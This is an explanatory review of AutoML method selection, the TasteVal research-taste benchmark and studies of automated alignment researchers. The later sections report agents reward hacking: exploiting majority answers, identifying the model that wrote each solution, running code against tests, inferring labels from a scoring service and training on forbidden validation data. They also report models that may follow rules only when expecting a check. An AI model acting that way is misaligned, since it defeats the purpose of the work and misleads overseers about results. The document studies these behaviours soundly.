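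The Opus agent and TPE were effectively tied, since the difference between them is much smaller than the variation between attempts. The Qwen agent did worse than random search when it could only adjust settings, because it soon settled on a narrow range and made small changes. Two other methods based on the same language model ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of trials, even though their input included every earlier failure. Random search did so in 56%. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that small and mid-sized language models have trouble keeping track of what a search has already found.

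In their hybrid, Centaur, CMA-ES does that tracking by keeping a running estimate of where the good settings lie. In 30% of trials, the language model receives this estimate and can replace the proposed settings with its own. With a language model of only 0.8 billion parameters, the hybrid scored 0.9766, slightly better than any classical method alone.

A second comparison separates inventing options from choosing among them. In *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning*, Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues (2026) first had an agent improve a neural network directly on four datasets. In each round, the agent (Claude Code with Opus 4.8) made a change, checked the validation score, and kept the change if the score rose. After 50 rounds, its results were 0.1% worse than those of a classical optimiser with the standard settings, and the agent had cost $20–50 per dataset.

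The team then had the agent write alternative versions of each part of the pipeline, such as new ways to transform the columns, without seeing any of the datasets. A classical optimiser searched the enlarged set of options. Its results were 1.3% better than with the standard options, at a cost of about $10 per type of model. This test used only four datasets, but in a larger one the added options improved results by 0.6% on average over 45 datasets.

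Sergazinov and colleagues attribute the difference to variety. A different combination won on each of the 18 datasets they examined, while the agent working alone tended to return to a few techniques. But the agent's additions made classification results 0.8% worse on medium and large datasets for one network, RealMLP, which already had a carefully tuned menu.

Language models can also add to the data that an AutoML system receives. In *Memory-Augmented LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Automated Feature Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), a group of agents created new columns from existing ones, which improved H2O AutoML's performance on every dataset tested.

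Comparisons on public datasets can overstate a language model's ability, because it may have seen the data or published solutions during training. *Generalization or Memorization?* (Sanatizadeh, Fatemi et al., 2026) compared a group of GPT-4o agents with three AutoML systems on five datasets from before the model's training cutoff and six from after it. The agents were competitive on the older datasets and clearly worse on the newer ones. On a dataset about postpartum depression, AutoGluon scored 0.997 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, and the agents scored 0.809. GPT-4o is an old model, and the agents predicted each row themselves instead of building a pipeline, so these results are weak evidence about how well current agents choose methods.

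### Selection overfitting

Any system that picks the option with the best validation score is subject to selection overfitting. The option wins partly on quality and partly by chance, so its score tends to be lower on new data.

Suppose a search scores 100 pipelines on 500 examples each, and every pipeline is right 80% of the time. By chance, some will get more than 400 right and some fewer. The standard deviation of a score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. If the pipelines make their errors independently, the highest of the 100 scores will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The winner will therefore score about 84.5%, although its accuracy on new data is still 80%.

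The table shows how the winner's expected score changes with the size of the search and the amount of validation data. The true accuracy is 80% throughout.

| Pipelines compared | 500 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82.8% | 80.9% |
| 100 | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| 1,000 | 85.8% | 81.8% |

The search can also pick the wrong pipeline. If one of the 100 pipelines has a true accuracy of 82% and the rest have 80%, the better one scores highest only about 9% of the time when there are 500 examples. An agent that runs only one method with many random seeds and reports the best run has the same problem.

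Real pipelines tend to fail on the same difficult examples, so their scores rise and fall together, which makes the effect smaller. If the scores had a correlation of 0.75, the apparent gain in the first example would halve, and the winning pipeline would appear to score about 82.2%.

A held-out test gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen pipeline's accuracy, provided that nobody uses the result to choose again, but it does not help the search pick a better pipeline. Cross-validation can help, because it scores each pipeline on more of the data, but it requires more training runs. When Feurer and colleagues' system had ten minutes per dataset and started from the portfolio, its error was 3.70 with holdout validation and 12.42 with ten-fold cross-validation, which trains each pipeline ten times. When time is short, comparing more pipelines less precisely can work better.

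### Data leakage and badly posed problems

Data leakage occurs when a model's training or selection uses information that would not be available in real use. A table for predicting hospital infections might include a column for antibiotics that doctors prescribed after diagnosing the infection. A model can use this column to get excellent scores, but it will be useless for warning doctors in advance. Leakage can also come from how the data is split. If each patient has several rows and the split is random, the same patient may appear in both the training and the test data, and the model can score well by recognising patients.

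Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies by hand and kept 51 for TabArena. Only 15 of the AutoML Benchmark's 104 datasets met their criteria. They rejected many datasets for reasons such as size, licence or duplication, and others because they had leaks that nobody could undo or needed a split by time or group instead of a random one. They also found datasets that had the same name in different studies but different columns, or even a different prediction target.

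Reusing a sound benchmark can also leak test data. TabArena repeats its tests with different splits, so a test row in one split is a training row in another. *TabFM-Auto* notes that choosing a pipeline on the first split's training data could inflate its scores on later splits, because their test rows may have influenced the choice.

An AutoML search cannot detect these mistakes because the CASH formula takes the data, the split and the loss as inputs, and the search varies only the algorithm and its settings. A leak lowers the validation loss, so the search will select the pipelines that exploit it most. A held-out test with the same leak will also give a misleadingly low loss.

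In the deception example, the team might use AutoML to build a detector for false claims about testing code. If all the true claims came from one version of the chat model and all the false ones from another, a pipeline could get a near-perfect score by recognising each version's writing style. Trying more pipelines, adding more examples from the same collection or testing on a random held-out part of it would not reveal the problem. To find it, someone would have to check where the examples came from, or test the detector on true and false claims from the same version.

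The same applies to the target and the metric. If 1% of patients have a disease, a pipeline that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate, and a search that maximizes accuracy may select it. Auto-sklearn's developers avoided this in their main tests by deciding, before the search began, to average the error rates for each class, which gives such a pipeline an error of 50%, the same as guessing.

An agent that reads column names and documentation could in principle question an antibiotics column or a split that mixes patients. Sergazinov and colleagues deliberately gave their agent no access to the datasets, to keep it from learning anything about the test data. This prevents one kind of leakage, but the agent also could not have noticed a leak that was already there.

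## Choosing experiments on a fixed problem: TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark from October 2026, tested how well language models design a series of experiments on a set machine learning problem, using each result to plan the next experiment. The data and the measure of success are fixed, as in an AutoML search, but the models don't have to choose from a list of options written by developers, as AutoML does.

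Jaffe and Sherburn divide research taste into choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. TasteVal covers only the last two, which they call experimental research taste. They measure it by how much computing time a researcher needs to reach a given result. Mahajan and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *TastyBench* that taste acts as a multiplier on computing power, because a researcher who picks the right experiments learns more from fewer of them. Using computing time as the measure means the tasks can be graded by outcome, whereas Baig, Joren and Benton scored models in *TASTE* (2026) by their agreement with expert preferences.

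### How a run works

In most tests of research agents, a low score can mean bad judgment or bad programming. TasteVal splits the work between a Researcher, which is the model or person under test, and a Coder, which is always Anthropic's model Opus 4.8. They work in a cycle:

1. The Researcher describes an experiment in words, without writing any code.
2. A language model acting as a monitor rejects the description if it dictates low-level details of the code or leaves research decisions to the Coder.
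3. The Coder writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (a powerful graphics processor, or GPU) and reports the results. A second monitor sends the report back if it contains advice or interpretation.
4. The Researcher reads the report, including the score on the validation data, and designs the next experiment.

The Coder also scores each submission on held-out test data, but the Researcher never sees that score. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first. Time spent thinking while the GPU is idle doesn't count towards the 40 hours. The Researcher marks one submission as official, and that submission's test score is the result of the run.

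Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks and keep them unpublished so that solutions can't leak into training data. The tasks include selecting training text, fine-tuning models, modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. They did publish one task that they had decided not to use. In that task, the Researcher must select 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The Coder trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is the model's average prediction error, with each language weighted equally.

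The pool for this task has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and 12 million of Zulu. Giving each language an equal share, about 55 million tokens, would require repeating all the Zulu text between four and five times. The Researcher has to decide whether this much repetition helps, how strictly to filter out spam and navigation menus, and which of these questions is worth several hours of GPU time.

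Twenty-four human experts did the same tasks with the same Coder and budgets. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the relevant literature first, and they could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline, so the AI models had to match the best of a few experts rather than a typical one. Each of the 20 models made six attempts per task, and all six count equally, not only the best.

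### The two multipliers

The compute multiplier compares how much GPU time the experts and the model needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours / model's GPU hours

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the lower of the two final scores. In their example, the expert reaches a final score after 40 hours and the model reaches that score after 20, so the multiplier is 40/20 = 2x. If the model had instead finished with the lower score after 40 hours, and the expert had passed that score after 10, the multiplier would be 10/40 = 0.25x.

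The performance multiplier ignores time and compares the final scores. It puts them on a scale where 0 is a deliberately naive solution and 1 is the best expert's:

performance multiplier = (model's score − naive score) / (expert's score − naive score)

In the paper's example, the model that was twice as fast also ended at 1.5 on this scale, so its performance multiplier is 1.5x. For a task scored by prediction error, this could mean that the naive solution had an error of 5.0, the expert 4.0 and the model 3.5.

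Both measures combine tasks using a geometric mean, which multiplies the values and takes a root. A model that is twice as fast as the expert on one task and half as fast on another therefore gets 1x overall.

### Putting older models on the human scale

The compute multiplier works badly when two researchers' scores are far apart. A model that never reaches the score of the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier however bad it is. If a model passes the expert's best score, only the time it took to reach that score counts, and further improvement doesn't change the multiplier.

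Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use three reference points, GPT-4, the human experts and Opus 5.0, and compare each model with the one closest to it in release date. They treat the experts as if they had been released with Opus 4.8. To convert between two neighbouring references, they use models within range of both. Suppose one such model is 3 times as efficient as GPT-4 and 0.1 times as efficient as the experts. The experts are then 30 times as efficient as GPT-4, so an old model that scores 2x against GPT-4 gets 2/30, or about 0.07x, on the human scale.

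The conversion assumes that the ratio between two references is the same at every score. The ratio varies up to ninefold between tasks, so Jaffe and Sherburn estimate it separately for each task. The newest models' results also need converting because their nearest reference is Opus 5.0, not the experts.

### Results

The table shows some of the results, all relative to the best expert on each task. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude.

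| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best human expert | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

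Opus 5.5 did significantly better than the experts. Its multiplier implies that it would need about 17 GPU hours to match what they achieved in 40. The intervals for Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.0 include 1, so these models could be somewhat worse than the best expert. The experts would have needed less than three GPU hours to match what o1 achieved in 40.

Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to do one of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated these refusals as missing data. When they scored everyone on only the other seven tasks, the two models' multipliers changed only slightly, to 2.25x and 1.68x.

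The models were also much cheaper than human experts. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the Coder and the GPU. A run with a human expert cost $9,123, about 30 times as much, and most of that was salary.

### Why efficiency accelerated and final scores did not

Until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best available models doubled about every 14 months. Since the release of GPT-5.2 that month, it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant change of pace.

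Both trends can hold because experiments have diminishing returns. The first few hours of a run improve the score much more than later ones. Suppose every doubling of GPU time adds 0.1 to the score, and the expert reaches 1.0 after 40 hours. A researcher who is twice as efficient reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and 1.1 after 40. One who is eight times as efficient reaches 1.0 after five hours and 1.3 after 40, so an eightfold increase in the compute multiplier raises the final score by only 30%.

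The measured results follow this pattern. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier rose about tenfold and the performance multiplier roughly tripled. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, less than a year apart, the compute multiplier rose another eightfold, but the performance multiplier rose by only 63%. The compute multiplier matters to someone short of GPUs, but the performance multiplier is the relevant measure of whether AI finds much better methods than people do. On that measure, Opus 5.5 leads the experts by 14%.

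The acceleration seems fairly robust, but its starting date is less certain. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs a thousand times, the best-fitting break fell on GPT-5.2's release in 48% of the samples and on a nearby release in most of the others. Comparing every model directly with the experts, instead of through the chain of references, hardly changed the doubling time.

### What good and bad runs did differently

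Older models such as o1 often found one working solution and spent the rest of the budget adjusting its settings. Newer models kept improving for longer. 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their test score after the first 30 GPU hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's.

The experts were still better at telling a real improvement from luck. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs first measured how much the score varied when only the random seed changed, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed, which exposes it to selection overfitting, a problem that also affects AutoML searches.

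People also worked in smaller steps, usually changing one thing per experiment. They proposed about 49 experiments per run and cancelled about five. Fable 5.1 proposed about 24, each often containing several training runs, and cancelled fewer than one on average. It seldom gave up on an idea partway through, except when there was a bug. Since Fable 5.1 still did at least about as well as the experts overall, its habits may hurt results less than they appear to, or it may have made up for them in other ways.

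The AI models and the experts were more alike in how original their solutions were. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model, Fable 5.0, search the literature and sort 540 of the AI models' official submissions into four classes. "Tuned" solutions follow an existing recipe, "composed" ones combine published parts, "modified" ones change the structure of a part, and "invented" ones contain a part that does not exist in the literature. Fable 5.0 found no invented solutions among these submissions or among about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. Runs with higher compute multipliers tended to have more composed and modified solutions and fewer tuned ones. Of the experts' submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% were composed, 8% were modified and none were invented.

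### Changing the conditions

Several further experiments tested how much the results depended on the set-up. One tested whether splitting the work between a Researcher and a Coder held the models back, since a researcher who writes the code can notice things that a report leaves out. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs itself, its compute multiplier was 0.80x, against 0.84x with the split, a difference well within the noise. Working alone, it did about three times as many training runs at about half the cost per run, and was slightly more likely to pursue chance improvements in the validation score.

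Opus 5.0's multiplier rose with more thinking, from 0.58x at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.97x at the medium setting and 1.29x at the highest. In another variant, the model had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This made it an estimated 1.38 times as efficient as at the highest setting, although the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no improvement. The model read more widely, often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing a result, and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early.

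An accurate prediction can make running an experiment unnecessary, so TasteVal also tests how well models predict results. Models read the description of an experiment and the earlier results from the same run, then predict its validation score. TasteVal measures their error relative to the typical change between one experiment and the next. Repeating the last score gave an error of 0.61, and random variation in training and scoring means the error can't fall below about 0.21. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures. Progress has been steady but slow, and on the current trend models would not close 90% of the gap until October 2030.

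The most informative test about research outside a benchmark removed the visible score. In "messy" versions of four tasks, the Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and had no validation data. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14x to 0.06x. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The models were also at a disadvantage in this comparison, because the experts worked on the normal versions, with a visible score.

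Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every run, so they had to choose a measure, which the normal tasks provide. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets similar to what it guessed the hidden data was. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and its tests often predicted the hidden score poorly.

### Rule violations

TasteVal gives models an obvious opportunity for reward hacking, because their only goal is a higher score. After each run, an auditing agent built on Opus 5.5 read the transcripts and logs and flagged submissions that had broken the rules to get their score. Jaffe and Sherburn checked each flagged submission by hand and threw out the confirmed cases.

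The most common violation was training on the validation data, which every task forbids. It accounted for a third of all invalid submissions. The validation data come from the same source as the test data, so training on them can raise the final score without a better research idea. It also means the validation score no longer shows reliably which experiment worked. Among the official submissions, the auditor found violations in up to 10% of runs for some models, but none for Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0 at its highest setting.

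Jaffe and Sherburn give part of the credit to careful prompts and to tasks that are hard to cheat on. The models' expectation of being checked may also have contributed. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 16 Fable 5.1 runs for this. In about half of them, the model discussed how a "grader" or "verifier" might judge its work, and it tended to follow the stricter reading of the rules. In one run it gave the risk of disqualification as its reason. A model that follows rules because it expects a check may behave differently when it expects none, so a clean record on a benchmark is limited evidence of how a model would behave in unsupervised research.

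### Is this research taste?

One objection to TasteVal is that it measures how well models optimise a metric, not their taste. The benchmark supplies the problem, the data and the number to improve, so a Researcher can do well by trying known techniques in a sensible order. The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a more general version of this argument in a comment on *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, which is about a different area of research. He argues that great science develops new models and concepts that can't be compared numerically with the old ones. On this view, researchers who judge their field by a rising score are moving away from its most important work.

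Much of Jaffe and Sherburn's own evidence supports the objection. They found no cases where the models invented a method, and they attribute the models' progress to "shallow and moderate optimization". They also say that their tasks are easy to check, give quick feedback, and don't involve choosing a problem. Scoring a submission typically takes under ten minutes.

But optimising a metric can still require judgment. Every Researcher had the same Coder, data and GPU, and the best models were many times as efficient as the older ones. Most of that difference has to come from which experiments the models chose and what they concluded from them. This judgment is part of taste under Neel Nanda's broad definition, which covers every open-ended decision in a project. Chris Olah's definition is mainly about finding good problems, which TasteVal hardly measures.

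Whether the skill carries over to research without a score matters more than what the skill is called. The messy tasks are the best evidence on this so far, and they suggest that a good part of the advantage depends on having a clear signal. Even in those tasks, someone else had chosen the problem and there was a hidden score. If the team in the deception example gave its project to Opus 5.5, the benchmark would be a reasonable guide to how efficiently the model could lower a given rate of false claims, but it would provide little evidence about whether the model would notice that the rate was the wrong thing to measure.

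### Forecasts based on the result

The same question affects what TasteVal implies about the speed of AI progress. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a simulation that forecasts when AI will take over AI research. To do so, they expressed the trend in terms of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale of general capability. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier has doubled for every 4.6 points on this index. The simulation had used about 8 points, based on expert judgment.

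| Outcome in the simulation | Original assumption | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Improving taste alone makes AI progress speed up continually | 51% | 88% |
| Superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median date of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |

They also applied the trend to an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues of when AI could keep improving AI software without extra human effort. Cunningham's team had estimated that current AI falls short of this. Adding better experiments as a second source of progress reverses that conclusion for most of the parameter values they consider plausible, but only if AI directs all the research. If a third of the research budget still pays for human researchers, the reversal holds for only the upper half of those values, and it disappears once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

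Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The calculations assume that efficiency gains on one GPU carry over to research on huge clusters, where many experiments run at once. The AI Futures result also assumes that the parts of taste that TasteVal leaves out, such as choosing problems, improve as fast as the parts it measures. If the omitted parts improve more slowly, the dates in the table are too early.

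## Choosing methods to fix alignment failures: Anthropic's automated researchers

TasteVal's tasks come mostly from general machine learning. In two 2026 studies, researchers working with Anthropic gave agents problems from alignment research and largely let them choose their methods. The agents could propose a training method, run it, read its score and decide what to try next.

### Training a strong model from a weak model's labels

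The first study, from April, concerns weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, and researchers simulate this situation with two existing models. A weak model, standing in for the people, labels a set of training examples and gets some wrong. A stronger model then trains on these labels. The problem is to find a training method that makes the stronger model outperform the weak one.

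Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters and a strong one with 4 billion. The models had to judge which of two chat replies was better. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak model's score on test data, S is the strong model's score after training with the method, and C is the strong model's score after training on the correct labels. If the weak model gets 60% of the pairs right, and the strong model gets 75% with the method and 80% with the correct labels, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. PGR is calculated the same way as gap closed, except that the weak model replaces the default and the strong model trained on correct labels replaces the oracle.

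Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days. Each had its own workspace, and they shared a forum for findings, a store of everyone's code and a service that returned the PGR for any set of predictions. Together they used 800 hours and about $18,000, and their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. Two of the study's human authors had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23.

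This comparison exaggerates how much better the agents are at choosing methods. The two researchers adapted known methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones, so 0.23 measures how well published methods work, not what people could devise. The agents also had much more time than the researchers, who would have put in about 110 hours if both worked eight hours a day for a week. The agents could also use the scoring service as often as they liked, so their best method may have scored well partly by chance. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was in effect a validation set. Luck probably doesn't explain most of the difference, though, because the best method did almost as well on mathematics data that the agents had not used to develop it.

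### How one of the methods works

One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.78, tries to work out which of the weak model's labels are wrong:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which reply is better, using several wordings and showing the replies in both orders. Record how strongly it leans each way.
2. For each pair of replies, note how confident the weak model was, which way the strong model leaned on average, how much its answers varied, and whether the two models agreed.
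3. Use this information to estimate how often the weak model is wrong on pairs of that kind.
4. Combine the weak model's label with the strong model's leaning, using Bayes' rule. This gives a probability that the first reply is really the better one.
5. Train the strong model on these probabilities instead of the original labels. Then use its new predictions to improve the estimates, and repeat.

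Suppose the strong model gives the first reply a 70% chance of being better, but the weak model prefers the second. If the weak model is right about 90% of such pairs, the probability that the first reply is better falls to (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9), or about 21%, so the method mostly keeps the weak model's label. If the weak model is right about only 60% of them, the same calculation gives 61%, so the method somewhat favors the first reply despite the label.

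Wen and colleagues describe most of the agents' methods as simple and intuitive, but they had expected many of the directions to fail. Scoring the agents by their agreement with these experts would have penalized some choices that turned out well.

### Different starting points kept the agents from converging

Wen and colleagues gave each agent in a team of nine a different, deliberately vague starting direction, and ran another team without directions. For example, they suggested that one agent use tools for studying a model's internal workings and that another change how much weight each training example gets. The team with directions improved faster and finished higher. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team without directions still reached almost three times the human baseline.

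To see what the two teams did differently, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of 11 families, such as data filtering, combining several models, and self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They then measured how evenly the agents were spread over the families at each moment, using Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of active agents working on family i. The entropy is 0 bits if all nine agents are using self-training, about 1.6 bits if they are spread evenly over three families, and about 3.2 bits if each is working on a different family. The entropy of the team without directions fell quickly as its agents came to work on a few families, especially self-training, while the team with directions stayed more diverse.

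More detailed guidance made the results worse. In early trials, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Many of these were again about self-training, and many that sounded well founded did not work. Agents that had committed to such ideas wasted computing time on them after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have moved on.

Performance also suffered when agents had to follow a fixed workflow of proposing an idea, planning, writing code, running a small test, training fully and analysing the results, in that order. Agents without a workflow often began with a small experiment to check the assumption behind an idea, and trained a full model only if the assumption held. These findings come from development runs that the researchers did not repeat at full scale, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison between the two teams, which itself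 included only one team of each kind.

Wen and colleagues also prefer agents to evolutionary search, which selects ideas by their scores alone. If a sound idea fails because training became unstable, the search may abandon the whole direction. An agent can sometimes tell from the training logs that the method was badly executed rather than badly chosen, then correct the settings and try again.

### Transfer to other data and to a production model

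The researchers then tested two of the agents' leading methods on a new task, judging whether solutions to mathematics and code problems were correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained judgments, which were much less accurate on code.

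A trial with a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, was less successful. The researchers used the label-correcting method described above to train the model to judge helpfulness, and the score improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but the full report identifies it as the one that had scored 0.78.

The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* gives the failed trial as much importance as the laboratory result. The trial is only weak evidence that the agents' methods can't work at scale, because the team tried one method with one simple way of reading the model's preferences. Those preferences were too weak to correct the labels. Both this failure and the one on code occurred because the method depended on a signal that was strong in the data the agents had used to develop the method but weak elsewhere.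 The agents had no reason to avoid such methods, because their score came from one dataset and one pair of models.

### Shortcuts that raised the score

Some of the agents' choices raised the PGR without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right and ignored the weak teacher. On code, agents worked out which language model had written each solution, because some models wrote correct code more often than others. Agents also ran the code against tests and took the answer from the results. In other cases, they inferred correct labels from changes in the score the service returned.

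These are cases of reward hacking and also bad method choices. The research question was how to train a model when nobody can check the answers. Running a program against tests is an excellent way to find out whether it works, but it checks the answers, so the researchers learn nothing from it about that question.

Seed picking was a less obvious case. An agent would train the same model with many random seeds, keep the one with the best score, use it to train the next generation, and repeat. Every step is ordinary machine learning practice, but much of the improvement comes from luck.

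None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten in hundreds of hours. Testing on harder or different examples of the same task did not reliably expose the shortcuts, because the same patterns held there. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified these entries. Wen and colleagues recommend testing every method on entirely new datasets, as they did with the two methods above.

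Anthropic concludes more broadly that if agents can run many experiments cheaply, the number of ideas they try may make up for poor research taste, or judgment about which ideas are promising. Evaluating the results then becomes the harder job. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further in his newsletter Import AI (2026), writing that people's only meaningful role in the study was setting research directions. But people also chose the problem, the datasets and the measure, and they had to recognise the shortcuts. The second study tested whether directions from experienced researchers help.

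### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten failures that researchers can already measure with benchmarks. They include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user against the evidence) and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions that someone has hidden in the data it processes. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a small open model for up to 48 hours:

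1. Four other agents survey the literature and write a shared guide to known methods.
2. Each of the five agents reads the guide and the results so far, ranks a few candidate methods, and writes a short paper about its first choice before it has any results.
3. Monitors check the code against the paper and the rules. A method may not use benchmark data or text from a more capable model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scores it.
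5. The agent posts the result for the others to see and starts again.

A method's score is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model's safety score and a perfect score. Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combine the benchmark scores with a geometric mean. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 43%, although the ordinary average is 63%. A method that closes none of the gap on at least one benchmark scores zero overall.

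The table shows the best method from each main run. The last column gives the time the team of five took to beat the best human proposal, for the seven failures that people made proposals for.

| Alignment failure | Safety gap closed | Hours to overtake best human proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 0.0 |
| Deception | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 14.5 |
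| Social bias | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | – |
| Power seeking | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | 40% | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | – |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 7.4 |

The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, another version of the paper, says the winning methods preserve this ability, while the version above says they "largely" preserve it. The weaker claim fits the data better, because scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods passed because the test had so few questions that the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

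### The comparison with 28 researchers

The human proposals came from 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each proposal. Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored the 30 proposals.

Anthropic illustrates the result with deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. The 85% is the average of the best methods from several runs, and an agent team typically tried about 150 methods, while the 20% is the average of six single proposals. The agents' lead was much smaller when comparing only the best methods. The best one in the agents' main run closed 82% of the gap, and the best of the researchers' six proposals closed 68%.

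The people also could not run or revise their proposals. On reward hacking and social bias, every human proposal scored zero, which can happen if a proposal fails to improve just one benchmark or reduces general ability too much. Running even one trial might have let them notice and correct such a problem. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

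On average, the agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long at about $4 an hour each cost roughly $130, plus the cost of the GPUs. An eight-hour human proposal cost $1,200.

On deception, the best human proposal and the agents' best method were versions of the same idea. In this failure, a model answers a question correctly but contradicts that answer under pressure, for example when a user offers a tip for a different one. Both methods collect the model's answers to plain questions and train it to give the same answers under pressure.

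The human researcher concentrated the training on prompts where the model had given in. The agent added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement in them was true, so that the model would learn to correct false statements without contradicting everything a user says. An experienced person had chosen the same basic approach, so the agents' advantage in this case seems to have come from refining it over many trials.

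In a separate experiment on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers. The best method closed only 4.5% of the gap when the agents could construct the examples freely, and 6.0% when they had to use public data as it was. Allowing one more technique, which keeps the trained model's predictions close to those of a frozen copy, raised the result to 18.7%. Unrestricted agents reached 26.4%. Each condition had only one run, but the differences suggest that the training objective mattered more than the choice of data.

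Agents can make choices like these by trial and error when a trial takes half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only when a model works on a task for days, because agents could test far fewer methods. For these failures, they suggest training models to predict which methods will work before anyone runs them.

### Tests on new benchmarks and larger models

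For each failure, the researchers withheld one benchmark from the agents to use as a test. The method that scored highest on the agents' own benchmarks for each failure beat the untrained model on all ten held-out tests. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

A further test used Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The selected methods improved the rating for almost every failure and conversation length. The audit is a more independent check than the held-out benchmarks, because the researchers had used those benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to audit.

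The audit also showed that, for both failures, nearly all the improvement came from reaching a method in the middle of the ranking. On deception, the untrained model was rated 7.5, the mid-ranked method brought that down to 5.4, and the winning method scored 5.7, which was no better given the margin of error. On prompt injection, the three ratings were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Continuing the search raised the benchmark score, but the researchers could not detect much further benefit in the audit. They checked only four methods for each failure, so they could have missed a small benefit.

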